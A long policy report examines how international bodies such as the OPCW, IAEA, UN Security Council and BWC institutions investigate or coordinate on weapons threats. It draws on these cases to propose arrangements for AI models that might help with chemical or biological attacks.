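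The UN inspectors in Syria did not say who had used chemical weapons. The UN's disarmament chief, Angela Kane, told reporters that their task was to find out "whether, not who", according to the OPCW-UN Joint Mission, which later oversaw the removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons. The narrow task probably helped the inspectors get in, since the Syrian government was both their host and a suspect. They still faced suspicion, and reporters asked why Syrian officials had travelled with the samples to a European laboratory when nobody from the opposition had. Sellström, who led the inspectors, replied that the guidelines required the mission to share samples with the host state, and that a piece of metal is harder to divide than a tube of blood.

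Kane also credited the investigation with making Syria join the Convention that autumn. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) gives a more convincing reason: Russia and the United States pressed Syria to join, and the Syrian government wanted to avoid American air strikes.

Four bodies investigated the attacks in all:

| Body | Who created it | What it could establish | Result |
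|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission, 2013 | UN Secretary-General | Whether somebody had used chemical weapons | Use in 5 of 16 alleged attacks |
| OPCW Fact-Finding Mission, from 2014 | OPCW Director-General | Whether somebody had used chemical weapons | Use confirmed or likely in 20 of 74 alleged cases by spring 2024 |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015–2017 | UN Security Council | Who was responsible | Syrian government forces in four attacks; the armed group ISIL at two places |
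| OPCW Investigation and Identification Team, from 2019 | OPCW member states | Who was responsible, in cases the joint mechanism had not settled | Five reports by January 2026 |

The Fact-Finding Mission began work once Syria was a member of the OPCW, but it too could report only whether an attack had taken place. The Convention did not require this limit. The International Peace Institute (2017) explains that OPCW inspectors investigating under Article IX examine whether a member state has used a chemical weapon. Under Article X, which deals with help for victims, they need not identify the attacker. The Fact-Finding Mission was not set up under either article. The OPCW says its mandate comes from the Director-General's general authority to uphold the Convention, reinforced by later decisions and by Syria's consent.

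By early 2015, the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chlorine was being used as a weapon "repeatedly and systematically", but no institution was responsible for identifying who was using it. That August, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2235 (2015)* created a joint body of the UN and the OPCW to do this. The joint body could name culprits only where the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemicals had at least likely been used as weapons. The Fact-Finding Mission had to hand over all its evidence, including medical records and interview tapes, and the joint body had to share anything it learned about other cases. Syria had to give access to people and places. The joint body's first report was due 90 days after it began work.

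This was among the best links between two institutions that diplomats have written, and it worked for two years. The joint body held Syrian forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for using the nerve agent sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also blamed ISIL for attacks in 2015 and 2016. But the Council had authorized it for only one year at a time, so a permanent member that disliked its findings could end it by blocking the renewal.

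Russia vetoed the renewal of the Joint Mechanism's mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun came out. The United Nations recorded 11 votes for renewal, two against and two abstentions. On 16 November Russia blocked an American draft, which UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons* counts as the tenth time it had stopped Council action on Syria. The next day 12 of the 15 members voted for a Japanese proposal to extend the mandate by 30 days, and Russia vetoed that too. In the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017), the Russian ambassador calls the body fundamentally flawed, while the American ambassador accuses Russia of shielding its ally. The complaints about method had some basis, since investigators had never been able to visit Khan Shaykhun, but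 a government that only wanted better methods could have accepted the 30-day extension.

*OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, called the result a "major gap". Britain and 11 other countries asked for a special session of the member states, only the fourth in the organisation's 21 years. On 27 June 2018 the members voted to have the OPCW's own staff identify perpetrators, by 82 to 24 with 26 abstentions according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Members can take such decisions by two-thirds of the votes cast, and none has a veto. Russia's UN ambassador had argued that only the Security Council could legitimately re-create such a body. In their decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2018), the members instead relied on treaty clauses that let them oversee the Convention and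 review compliance with it.

The new team started in June 2019 with a broad task, but it cannot compel anyone to give evidence, convict a person or rule that a state has broken the treaty. It looks for "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone was responsible, and sends its reports to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN. It also passes evidence to a separate UN body that prepares files for criminal courts.

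The identification team's fifth report, issued in January (OPCW, 2026), shows how slowly the system can work. On 1 October 2016 a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder near a hospital in the town of Kafr Zeita, injuring 35 people whom investigators identified and affecting dozens more. The Fact-Finding Mission reported on the attack in January 2022. The identification team then reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and concluded more than nine years after the attack that the helicopter belonged to the Syrian air force. Syria cooperated with the team for the first time in this case, because President Assad had fled in December 2024 and the new government opened the country to inspectors.

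Funding is another weakness. The team needed about €1.3 million a year in 2024 and 2025. The OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2025) lists this as voluntary funding, with contributions or pledges from 23 states and the European Union. The sum is small, but a body that investigates governments has to ask governments for it repeatedly. In June 2025 the Director-General brought the work of both teams, and of the staff who check Syria's declarations, into a single office. That should help them share information, but with some loss of outside scrutiny.

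Penalties were light. The chemical weapons watchdog suspended Syria's voting rights until July 2026, but Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension "largely symbolic".

The agreements of 2011 and 2012 are the easiest part to copy for AI. An AI institute and a chemical weapons inspectorate could agree now on who would collect which evidence after an attack carried out with the help of an AI model. The fate of the joint body also shows the risk of giving an investigator a short mandate that one interested government can let lapse.

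The investigations themselves would transfer less well to AI. If a poisoner had used a chatbot, existing methods might identify the person and the chemical, but no institution would have to establish which model had helped or whether its help had mattered. The evidence would also be easier to lose. The OPCW kept the remains of the Kafr Zeita cylinder in storage from April 2017 and could measure and test them years later. Records of a conversation with a model are held by a company that may routinely delete them, so somebody would need the power to order their preservation within days. AI investigators could have an easier job in one respect, because a national court can order a company to hand over its records, whereas nobody could order the Assad government to do so.

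### Three agencies for biotechnology

In Syria, governments created new mandates only after people had died, but the United States tried to divide responsibility for genetic engineering before most of its products existed. On 26 June 1986 the White House science office issued the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. The office had decided that Congress did not need to write a new law because existing laws already covered the products companies would make. Regulators would judge a product by its characteristics and use, regardless of the technique used to make it.

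Three agencies shared the work. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) dealt with risks to plants and livestock, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with pesticides and many microbes, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with food and medicines. When more than one agency was responsible for a product, the framework called for a lead agency and coordinated reviews. For example, all three agencies reviewed maize that makes its own insecticide. USDA asked whether the plant could become a pest, EPA assessed the insecticide and FDA looked at the food.

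For products like this, the system worked reasonably well. American farmers now grow engineered crops on most of their maize, soya and cotton land, and nobody has shown that an approved variety made people ill. Only part of this record can be credited to the framework, because the crops may have been safe anyway.

The trouble arose where the agencies' responsibilities met. In 1998 EPA allowed farmers to grow a maize variety called StarLink for animal feed but not for human food, because the insecticide it produced might cause allergies. Farmers, grain merchants and millers handle feed and food maize with the same equipment, and no agency had a practical way to keep them apart. In 2000 campaigners found StarLink in taco shells, and food companies recalled hundreds of products. Health officials tested people with suspected reactions and found no evidence that StarLink had caused them. EPA then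 stopped approving crops for feed alone.

Other products fitted none of the agencies well:

| Product | Awkward fit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing salmon | The law had no category for engineered animals | FDA treated the altered DNA as an animal drug and approved it in 2015, about 20 years after the company first applied |
| Mosquitoes with offspring that die young | An animal that works as a pesticide | FDA reviewed them first; in 2017 it passed such products to EPA, which allowed a trial in 2020 |
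| Weedkiller-resistant lawn grass | USDA's rules depended on the use of plant pests, such as certain bacteria, to alter a plant | The company used a different technique, and in 2011 USDA said that it had no authority |

The grass is the most instructive case. USDA's lawyers had tied its authority to plant pests because, in 1986, engineers commonly inserted new genes using bacteria that infect plants. The bacteria were a stand-in for the risk. Once companies learned to insert genes by other means, the rule no longer covered plants like the grass, which was just as resistant to weedkiller. AI laws use stand-ins too. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. A rule based on that number alone would not cover models that reach the same abilities with less computing power, so the Act also lets the Commission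 designate models on other grounds.

The White House revised the framework in 1992, mainly to tell agencies to focus on risk rather than technique, and again in January 2017. The EPA's *Update to the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology* (2017) describes the later revision as a full summary of the three agencies' roles, with case studies of how a developer would proceed and a table of responsibilities by product type. Companies had waited 30 years for such a table. The Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, objected in *2017 Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology Released* (2017) that the government had clarified existing duties without changing any of them.

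That criticism is fair, since the table gave no agency any new authority. The National Academies' *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017) warned that regulating future products under existing statutes could lead to gaps and redundancies. Gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, are one example, because they do not clearly fall under laws written for crops, drugs and pesticides. USDA rewrote its own rules in 2020, but a federal court struck them down in December 2024. Congress has still not overhauled the underlying laws.

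The framework sorts products by their intended use, so it suits AI products with a definite use. A medical regulator can assess a model that reads X-rays, much as the FDA assesses an engineered medicine. A general-purpose model fits the framework badly because it has thousands of uses. Existing laws were largely enough for the products in development in 1986, but the American experience also suggests that officials should test whether this is still true every few years.

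### A joint plan for radiation emergencies

Nuclear accidents forced international organisations to coordinate earlier than other disasters did. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told its neighbours nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected radioactive dust. Within five months governments had negotiated two treaties. One obliges a state to warn of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders, and the other organises help for a state that asks for it. Both make the IAEA the central point of contact.

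The IAEA could not manage such an emergency alone. A radioactive cloud raises questions about medicine, food, weather, aircraft and ships, and each belongs to a different organisation. A standing committee, now called the Inter-Agency Committee on Radiological and Nuclear Emergencies, brings them together, with the IAEA as its secretariat. Since 2000 its members have published and repeatedly revised a joint plan that describes who does what:

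| Organisation | Main task in an emergency |
|---|---|
| IAEA | Receives the warning, passes it on and coordinates the other organisations |
| WHO | Advises on health |
| Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | Works with the IAEA on contaminated food and farmland |
| World Meteorological Organization | Arranges forecasts of where the wind will carry radioactive material |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | Deals with the safety of air traffic |
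| International Maritime Organization | Deals with the safety of shipping |

The plan records what each of these organisations has already agreed to do, so that their staff do not have to work it out during an accident. It gives them no new powers. It covers emergencies from any cause, including sabotage, so the organisations can start work without first deciding whether an event was deliberate.

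The IAEA tests the arrangements with exercises at three levels. The simplest check whether national contact points answer a message, sometimes without warning and outside office hours. The middle level tests one part of the response, such as a request for assistance. Every three to five years, a full exercise simulates a severe emergency in a real country, and dozens of governments and many of the organisations take part for a day or more. The duty desk in the first draft of the worked example, which nobody staffs at weekends, would fail at the simplest level.

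The plan's hardest test began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and three reactors melted down. The organisations did not have to argue about who was in charge of which subject. The IAEA staffed its emergency centre around the clock, the committee's members conferred regularly, and weather centres modelled the spread of the radioactive material. By the end of the month, a joint FAO and IAEA team was in Japan advising local officials on how to monitor food.

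The Fukushima accident in 2011 showed a weakness in the international arrangements for nuclear accidents, which limited what the IAEA could tell the world. Its member states had asked it to pass on information that the affected state had confirmed, but had not clearly asked it to judge how an accident might develop. In the first days Japan knew little about the state of the reactors, and governments that wanted a forecast made their own. Japan evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the plant, while the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away. In September 2011 the IAEA's members widened its role to include analysing the available information and forecasting how an accident might develop.

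An AI version of the plan would cost little and require no treaty. The network of AI institutes, the OPCW, WHO and Interpol could write down what each would do if a model contributed to an attack, exchange telephone numbers and practise. The warning that sets the plan in motion would be harder to copy. States have a treaty duty to report nuclear accidents, and radiation reveals accidents that states try to hide, as it did in 1986. A dangerous ability in a model leaves no trace that a neighbouring country could detect, and at present most international bodies would first hear of such a danger from the news. A joint plan for AI would therefore depend on developers and governments reporting dangers they could easily conceal.

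### UN exercises for chemical and biological attacks

The UN has considered whether the radiation model would work for other weapons. A working group of its counter-terrorism task force, with the OPCW and the IAEA in leading roles, studied how international organisations would coordinate after a terrorist attack. Its 2010 report covered nuclear and radiological attacks, and its 2011 report covered chemical and biological attacks. A second project examined whether the agencies could work together in practice and whether they would tell the public the same thing. For that project, the OPCW hosted a tabletop exercise in The Hague in January 2017, in which officials talked through their response to an imagined attack.

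The studies found plenty of expertise but no chemical or biological counterpart to the radiation committee and its plan. The OPCW can help a member state after a chemical attack, WHO can help treat the victims, and the UN's humanitarian office can coordinate relief, but they had no common plan. Arrangements for biology were weaker because, although WHO could deal with an outbreak as a health matter, the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectorate.

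A tabletop exercise is useful for finding this sort of gap, because a facilitator can ask who makes the next call and see whether anyone answers. It reveals much less about how participants would perform in a real attack, since they are already at the meeting, know that an attack is coming and lose nothing by promising help. Unannounced messages, like those the IAEA sends to its contact points, would better test whether anybody is on duty.

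New technology has made the shortage of coordination more obvious. In *Building an Integrated and Enduring WMD-RT Community of Practice*, a 2025 programme for a meeting on weapons of mass destruction and new technology, Wilton Park, a British government conference centre, lists separate efforts by the IAEA, WHO, the OPCW and Interpol to follow developments such as AI, and describes them as largely "siloed, opportunistic and/or ad hoc". It also mentions that lending staff between institutions had worked when health and police specialists first joined the field. A chemist from the OPCW who spent a year at AISI would know whom to call in an emergency, which might be as useful as a formal agreement. An exercise on AI could start with the questions of who contacts the developer and what that person can require the developer to do, which earlier exercises had no reason to cover.

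### Resolution 1540 and its reports

The cases so far involved a handful of institutions, but Resolution 1540 divides responsibility among all 193 UN members. The Security Council adopted it in April 2004, soon after investigators exposed a network led by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan that had sold nuclear technology to several countries. No treaty dealt properly with private sellers, and negotiating one would have taken years.

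Each government must control sensitive materials by accounting for them, protecting them physically and policing its borders and exports. It also had to send a first report to the 1540 Committee within six months. After that, states add information when they think it appropriate or when the Committee asks, with no annual deadline (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, 2026). The Committee's experts enter each country's measures in a standard table, which shows where a law seems to be missing.

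Smith and colleagues give figures from the UN's review of 2022:

| Step | States | Share of 193 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a first report | 185 | 96% |
| Sent additional information | 124 | 64% |
| Sent a national action plan | 38 | 20% |
| Sent neither a report nor a plan | 8 | 4% |

Almost every government took the first step, which was a good result because many had resented the resolution, through which 15 states had in effect made law for everyone. Fewer governments took each further step. Smith and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of staff and continuity, and much less to political resistance. The official who writes the report usually has to collect facts from health, customs, police and defence ministries without authority over any of them. When that official changes jobs, their knowledge may be lost. The explanation is plausible, but a government that does not want to report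 can also claim to be short of staff.

Smith and colleagues suggest that AI could draft reports and point out contradictions between them, but that officials might then understand less of what they sign. The larger problem, which better drafting would not solve, is that the reports describe laws rather than results. A state can describe an excellent export law that its customs officers have never applied, and the Committee would have difficulty detecting this.

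A state's report also cannot make up for a lack of control over its territory. ISIL used mustard agent in the Syrian town of Marea in 2015, eleven years after the Security Council had ordered all states to keep such weapons from such groups. The order bound the Syrian government, which had lost much of the country and was using chemical weapons itself.

The Council could pass a similar resolution on AI, requiring every state to stop private groups from using models to make weapons of mass destruction. It would apply even to countries that would never join a new agency. But the United States and China both have vetoes and would probably accept only duties that suited them. Reporting would also be a problem. Most governments would have no frontier developer to report on, and the two or three whose reports mattered most would have to include the information they least wanted to share. If every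 state had to file the same report, 96 per cent could do so and the Committee could still learn little about the models that mattered. The Council would do better to require each state with a frontier developer to name one office to receive warnings about its models, and to let the Committee call that office to check that someone answers.

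## Chemical weapons and the OPCW

The OPCW can send inspectors into private factories in almost every country, but it cannot compel an AI developer to answer its questions. Its authority covers companies that make, use or trade particular chemicals above set amounts, and a developer whose model explains how to make a poison may never handle any of those chemicals.

### What a factory has to declare

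National Authorities collect reports from companies and send them to The Hague in yearly declarations. The Convention sets the lowest reporting thresholds for the chemicals with the fewest peaceful uses:

| Chemicals | Example | Declaration required above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams, for research, medical or pharmaceutical work | Every declared facility |
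| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes | 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration threshold |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other synthetic organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

A newly designed poison would fall into the last row until the member states added it to a schedule, so a factory could make tonnes of it before having to report anything.

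Exporters and importers both report their trade in scheduled chemicals, so OPCW staff can look for shipments that one country declared and the other did not. In practice, staff spend much of their time typing in data from declarations. About 90 states submit declarations, in six languages, and the OPCW working group on AI found that nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwriting. Declarations can range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages.

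### How inspections work

The OPCW chooses most ordinary chemical plants for inspection partly at random. It gives the government five days' notice, and the visit lasts up to a day. Plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals get two days' notice and a visit of up to four days. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration, and may take samples to check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites qualify for inspection. At the rate planned for 2026, 210 inspections a year, the average site would wait more than 20 years to be inspected. The OPCW visits sites that handle the most dangerous chemicals much more often.

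For sites outside this routine, a member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state. The 41-member Executive Council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member state is known to have demanded one.

Governments prefer to ask for explanations under Article IX, which lets a member request one from another state through the Council. That state has ten days to reply. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records that five European governments made such a request to Russia on 5 March. The Council's chair forwarded it the same day. Three weeks before the request, the five governments had announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with a toxin.

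OPCW staff cannot open such cases themselves. In his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias said that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative" on allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war. If staff need a request to investigate a reported gas attack, they would very likely need one to investigate a chatbot.

### Where an AI company would meet the Convention

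| What the company does | What the Convention means for it |
|---|---|
| Trains or sells a general-purpose model | Nothing to declare; national criminal law should forbid it to help knowingly with a chemical weapon |
| Sells software that plans how to make molecules | The same |
| Runs an automated laboratory for customers | Declarations only if the laboratory exceeds the limits on quantity |
| Makes a Schedule 1 chemical to check a model's advice | National controls; a government-approved facility if the work counts as defence against chemical weapons |
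| Uses AI to run a chemical factory | The usual declarations and inspections, but no form asks about the software |

The company with the unreleased model is in the first row. Another government worried about the model could try an Article IX request, but it would have to put its question to the company's government and link it to possible non-compliance with the treaty. The company's government might have no legal power to get the answer.

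The National Authority is the most promising route because its powers come from national law, which a legislature can extend. The legislature could let the National Authority question AI developers, or require developers to report dangerous chemical results to it. Either change could be made without the consent of other OPCW members, but it would not bind developers abroad.

### The working group's report

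Arias set up the working group to find out how AI might affect the Convention. The group had 15 members from 14 countries and a one-year mandate that ended on 31 December 2025. It met in The Hague in April and September and in Shanghai in June, and heard 26 presentations. The European Union and the United States paid for much of its work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. In March 2026 the OPCW published the group's report, which is about 120 pages long and makes 16 recommendations.

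The group wrote that the OPCW "does not have a mandate to provide governance for the misuse of ...", but thought it could help fill gaps, for instance by contributing to certification standards for AI in chemistry. In the presentation *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss, the advisory board's secretary, and Mousannif, the group's vice-chair, describe the group's analysis as scientific and leave the politics to the Director-General and the member states.

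Half of the recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI. The group wants software that turns declarations into a searchable database, with experts checking each record. It also proposes an internal chatbot, better analysis of chemical samples, simulated plants for training inspectors, and AI tools to look for threats that the schedules miss. The OPCW would have to hire data scientists and software engineers to do any of this well.

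These proposals are fairly easy to carry out because the OPCW controls the work. The IAEA already has an internal chatbot and is developing software to process states' reports on computers with no internet connection. The IAEA keeps each report exactly as the state submitted it, because a mistake might be a clue. The working group recommended the same rule for the OPCW and suggested starting with a small pilot.

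The other eight recommendations reach beyond the organisation:

| Recommendation | Who is to act | Who has to cooperate | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching AI | "The OPCW" | Outside experts | Which office does it, and how often |
| Monitor automated laboratories | "The OPCW" | Universities and companies | Whether they must answer questions |
| Strengthen outside relationships | Secretariat | UN bodies, governments and others | Which AI institutions to approach |
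| List vendors of AI tools for chemical synthesis | Secretariat | Vendors | What happens if a vendor ignores a warning |
| Build partnerships with AI developers, chemists and publishers | "The OPCW" | Developers, chemists and journals | Which ones, and what they would promise |
| Write indicators of AI misuse | "The OPCW" | National authorities | How authorities would obtain the evidence |
| Train member states | Secretariat | Member states | Who pays |
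| Pair states strong in AI with states new to it | Member states and the Secretariat | Both states in each pair | Which states |

The Secretariat is the OPCW's permanent staff, while "the OPCW" could mean the staff, the Director-General or the member states. Seven of the eight internal recommendations give the Secretariat a task. Only four of the eight external ones do, and one of those shares the task with member states. None of the 16 sets a deadline. The group drew up a detailed RACI (responsible, accountable, consulted, informed) chart for software inside the OPCW, but nothing comparable for the OPCW's dealings with AI companies, where confusion is more likely.

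### Laboratories, vendors and signs of misuse

The group distinguished cloud laboratories, which are robotic laboratories that customers use over the internet, from self-driving laboratories, in which AI also chooses each experiment based on the results of the last. With both, someone can design a chemical in one place while the ingredients are bought in another, so monitoring purchases shows only part of what is happening. The OPCW could start monitoring cloud laboratories quite cheaply. The group cites a 2025 paper by RAND, an American research institute, that identified only 15 organisations running them.

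Vendors of synthesis-planning software are harder to track. Their tools work backwards from a desired molecule to the steps for making it, and some vendors do not check who their customers are. The group discussed a well-known study in which researchers adapted a commercial drug-discovery model to propose highly toxic molecules instead of medicines. The model produced tens of thousands of molecules that were predicted to be highly toxic. The study showed that a small change of purpose could make a medical tool dangerous, although predicting that a molecule is toxic is far from producing a working weapon.

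With a list of vendors, the OPCW would know whom to warn. A poisoner might also use the list to find vendors who don't vet their customers, so the Secretariat would probably have to keep part of it secret. Some tools are open-source programs that anyone can download and run. For those, the OPCW might be able to contact only the original programmers, who can no longer control the copies.

The group's indicators of misuse are meant to help national authorities recognise suspicious behaviour. They broadly cover dangerous requests with no plausible legitimate purpose, unusual patterns of use and attempts by users to hide their identity. AI companies hold most of this evidence, but the group did not propose requiring them to share it. Some researchers want disclosure to be compulsory. Without such a law, an authority would have little evidence to check against the indicators.

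Even with the records, false alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a service has a million users, ten of whom want to make a weapon. An indicator that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, would produce about 10,000 alerts. Fewer than one in 1,000 would be correct. Companies would therefore have to combine several indicators and have people review the results before calling the police. Many of the people wrongly flagged would be chemists, because their ordinary work looks most like making a weapon.

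### What the member states did with the report

The Executive Council discussed AI on 11 March 2026. Eighteen delegations spoke, and the Council took no decision. The working group's report still needed adoption by the Scientific Advisory Board, the OPCW's permanent panel of scientists, and then the Director-General's endorsement. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) gives 5 to 8 May 2026 as the dates of the board's next session. Adoption and endorsement would make the recommendations official advice but would not oblige a state or company to follow them. Any large new expense would need the approval of the Conference of the States Parties, which meets each November.

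In March, Attas (2026) spoke for the EU and 13 other countries in *Statement of the European Union*. He welcomed the report, asked for outside experts and civil society to stay involved, and offered more voluntary funding. Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany*, also from March, welcomed the creation of a post for an AI adviser at the OPCW. The adviser could follow up on the recommendations.

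India (2026) was more reserved. It took note of the recommendations and asked for consultations among member states on how to carry them out, including what they would cost and how they would affect the Secretariat's structure and priorities. It also promoted its own Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools for building AI responsibly.

China (2026) emphasised training. China had held a workshop on AI with the OPCW in Shanghai in 2025, with nearly 40 participants from 28 countries, and planned a second in Hangzhou in 2026. Such workshops support the recommendations on training and may introduce officials to one another, but they do not commit Chinese developers to test their models or share the results.

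### A possible channel to the AI institutes

The working group mentioned Britain's AISI in its survey of AI governance but did not recommend a link with it. Such a link would give AISI access to the chemists it lacks. It would also help the OPCW follow AI, because many of the important advances happen outside chemistry, as the working group admitted.

| Institution | What it would supply | What it would keep to itself |
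|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Chemists to grade answers, advice on test questions, explanations of what the Convention covers, contacts in National Authorities | Member states' confidential declarations |
| AI institutes | Testing methods, overall results, early notice of new abilities, training for OPCW staff | Developers' trade secrets and any answers that would help a poisoner |

For the unreleased model, AISI would run the tests on its own computers. Two or three chemists nominated by the OPCW, with British security clearance, would write the marking scheme and grade the answers in a secure room at AISI. They would not take the answers away. The OPCW would receive only a grade and a short description of the kind of help the model gave, such as planning or troubleshooting. AISI would give the full result to the British government, which would decide whether to warn the National Authority or other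 countries.

Between tests, the two institutions could meet a few times a year to discuss what has changed. Each would also need an emergency phone line staffed day and night.

The OPCW should receive so little because it serves 193 governments, which sometimes have a right to see what it writes. This is true even though it has strict confidentiality rules and keeps sensitive data on computers isolated from outside networks. In January 2026, its inspectors went to a Syrian military base to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders and found the cylinders gone. Syrian officials said they had been destroyed at a scrapyard. The Secretariat wrote to Syria about this, and a 2013 Council decision then required it to send the letter to every member state.

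That decision applied only to Syria, but it would worry a developer's lawyers. If AISI sent the OPCW a model's most dangerous answers, some members might demand copies during a later dispute with other members. A written agreement should therefore specify which results the OPCW may hold, who may read them and when it must delete them. It should also allow a developer to object to the disclosure of a trade secret, but not to suppress the grade.

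### What the treaty already allows

Most of this could begin without amending the Convention:

| Step | Who could approve it |
|---|---|
| Regular meetings and exchange of testing methods | The Director-General and each institute |
| A new group of scientific advisers that includes institute staff | The Director-General, in consultation with the advisory board |
| Lending staff | The Director-General and the government concerned, if somebody pays |
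| Chemists to grade one country's tests | Possibly the Director-General, at that government's request |
| A formal agreement with the international network of AI institutes | The Executive Council and the Conference of the States Parties |
| A duty on states to declare models, or routine inspections of developers | An amendment, followed by national laws |

The legal basis for grading tests is the least certain. Article VIII lets OPCW staff give technical help in carrying out the Convention to any member state that asks. Ukraine has used this provision during the war with Russia. OPCW teams made three visits and confirmed a riot-control agent in battlefield samples. Britain could argue that preventing its AI companies from helping poisoners is also part of carrying out the Convention. A government that disliked the idea could reply that the provision covers chemicals, not chatbot answers.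 Britain would be wise to explain its plan to the Council first, even if the plan needed no vote.

The OPCW has some precedent for talking to developers directly. Its meeting of AI experts in April 2024 involved IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture, according to *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons* (Kiyaei and Roul, 2025). For testing, the OPCW would do better to work through the institutes, because they can compare several companies' models and have no product to sell.

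China complicates the design because it belongs to the OPCW but not to the network of AI institutes, and it may suspect that a channel to the network would give its rivals influence over the OPCW. The OPCW could reduce this problem by offering the same terms to any member with a public institution that tests models. A Chinese institution could then ask for chemists to grade its tests, even if it refused to share results with AISI. The two institutions would at least be using chemists with a similar idea of what counts as dangerous.

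### Money, staff and peaceful chemistry

The OPCW has little money to spare. Arias called Syria its most complex and resource-intensive task. His staff had raised 26 questions about Syria's declarations since 2014, and 19 were still unresolved in March 2026. More than 100 sites may have been involved in Syria's former chemical weapons programme. Member states could reasonably ask why the OPCW should spend money on hypothetical poisonings aided by chatbots while chemical weapons may still be stored in Syria.

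A channel would cost little by comparison, though. If two full-time specialists cost €200,000 a year each, including travel and equipment, they would take up about 0.5% of the OPCW's 2026 budget. The money offered by the EU could pay for a trial. But voluntary funding can stop when a donor loses interest, so the regular budget should cover at least the person who answers calls.

Finding the right people may be harder than paying for them. AI companies can offer much higher salaries, and the OPCW has long limited most of its staff to about seven years of service, so experts leave even when they are happy there. The channel would partly address this, since the OPCW would not have to build its own team to test models. It would still need a few people who understood the results well enough to question them. If it had only one AI adviser, the OPCW's own chatbot and declarations software could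 take up all of that person's time.

The objection about peaceful chemistry comes from Article XI, which protects trade and scientific exchange in chemistry for permitted purposes. India insists that states must apply it without discrimination. The OPCW (2025) reports that participants at the AI conference it hosted with Morocco in Rabat in October 2024 also stressed that every region should benefit from the technology. Many developing countries have complained for years that the Australia Group's export controls keep useful chemicals and equipment from them, and they may see controls on AI tools the same way.

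This objection is strong against some of the safeguards the working group considered. If vendors had to check customers' identities, a cautious company might refuse everyone from a country it did not know well. A university chemist in Nairobi could lose access to a tool that a less careful chemist in Boston could still use. The objection is much weaker against the proposed channel, which would assess models without deciding who may use them.

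The OPCW could still help by asking vendors to judge customers by their work and institution instead of their nationality, and to give anyone they refuse a reason and a way to appeal. National Authorities could confirm that local laboratories are genuine, which would give chemists in smaller countries a reason to want a competent National Authority.

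## Biological weapons without an inspection agency

OPCW chemists could grade a model's answers about poisons from a secure room at AISI, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent experts for AISI to borrow if the model gives worrying answers about viruses. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres complained in a video message on 7 December 2026 that the Convention had no permanent body to assess science, no mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance.

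The ban may still have done a lot of good. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. It is hard to know how much the treaty contributed, because many governments may have had little use for such weapons anyway.

### Who can decide what

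| Body | When it works | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Review conference | About every five years; the next is due in 2027 | Create new bodies, set their tasks and agree on how to read the treaty |
| Meeting of States Parties | A few days each December | Manage the yearly programme |
| Working Group on strengthening the Convention | 15 days a year from 2023 to 2026 | Recommend changes to the review conference |
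| Implementation Support Unit | All year | Organise meetings, collect reports and help members that ask |

The support unit is fragile. It has only four staff, and member states created the fourth post only for 2023 to 2027. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed making that post permanent and adding three more. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), negotiators agreed in February 2026 to give the unit a larger role but left the number of staff blank.

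The Working Group decides everything by consensus, so the chair can declare a text adopted only if no delegation objects. Negotiators cannot outvote an objecting government the way the OPCW's members outvoted Russia in 2018, when they gave the OPCW's staff the task of identifying attackers.

Requiring consensus also makes partial agreement fragile. The chair marks a paragraph yellow when delegates accept it in informal talks and green when they accept it in a formal session. If the group fails to adopt the whole report, no government has to stand by the green paragraphs.

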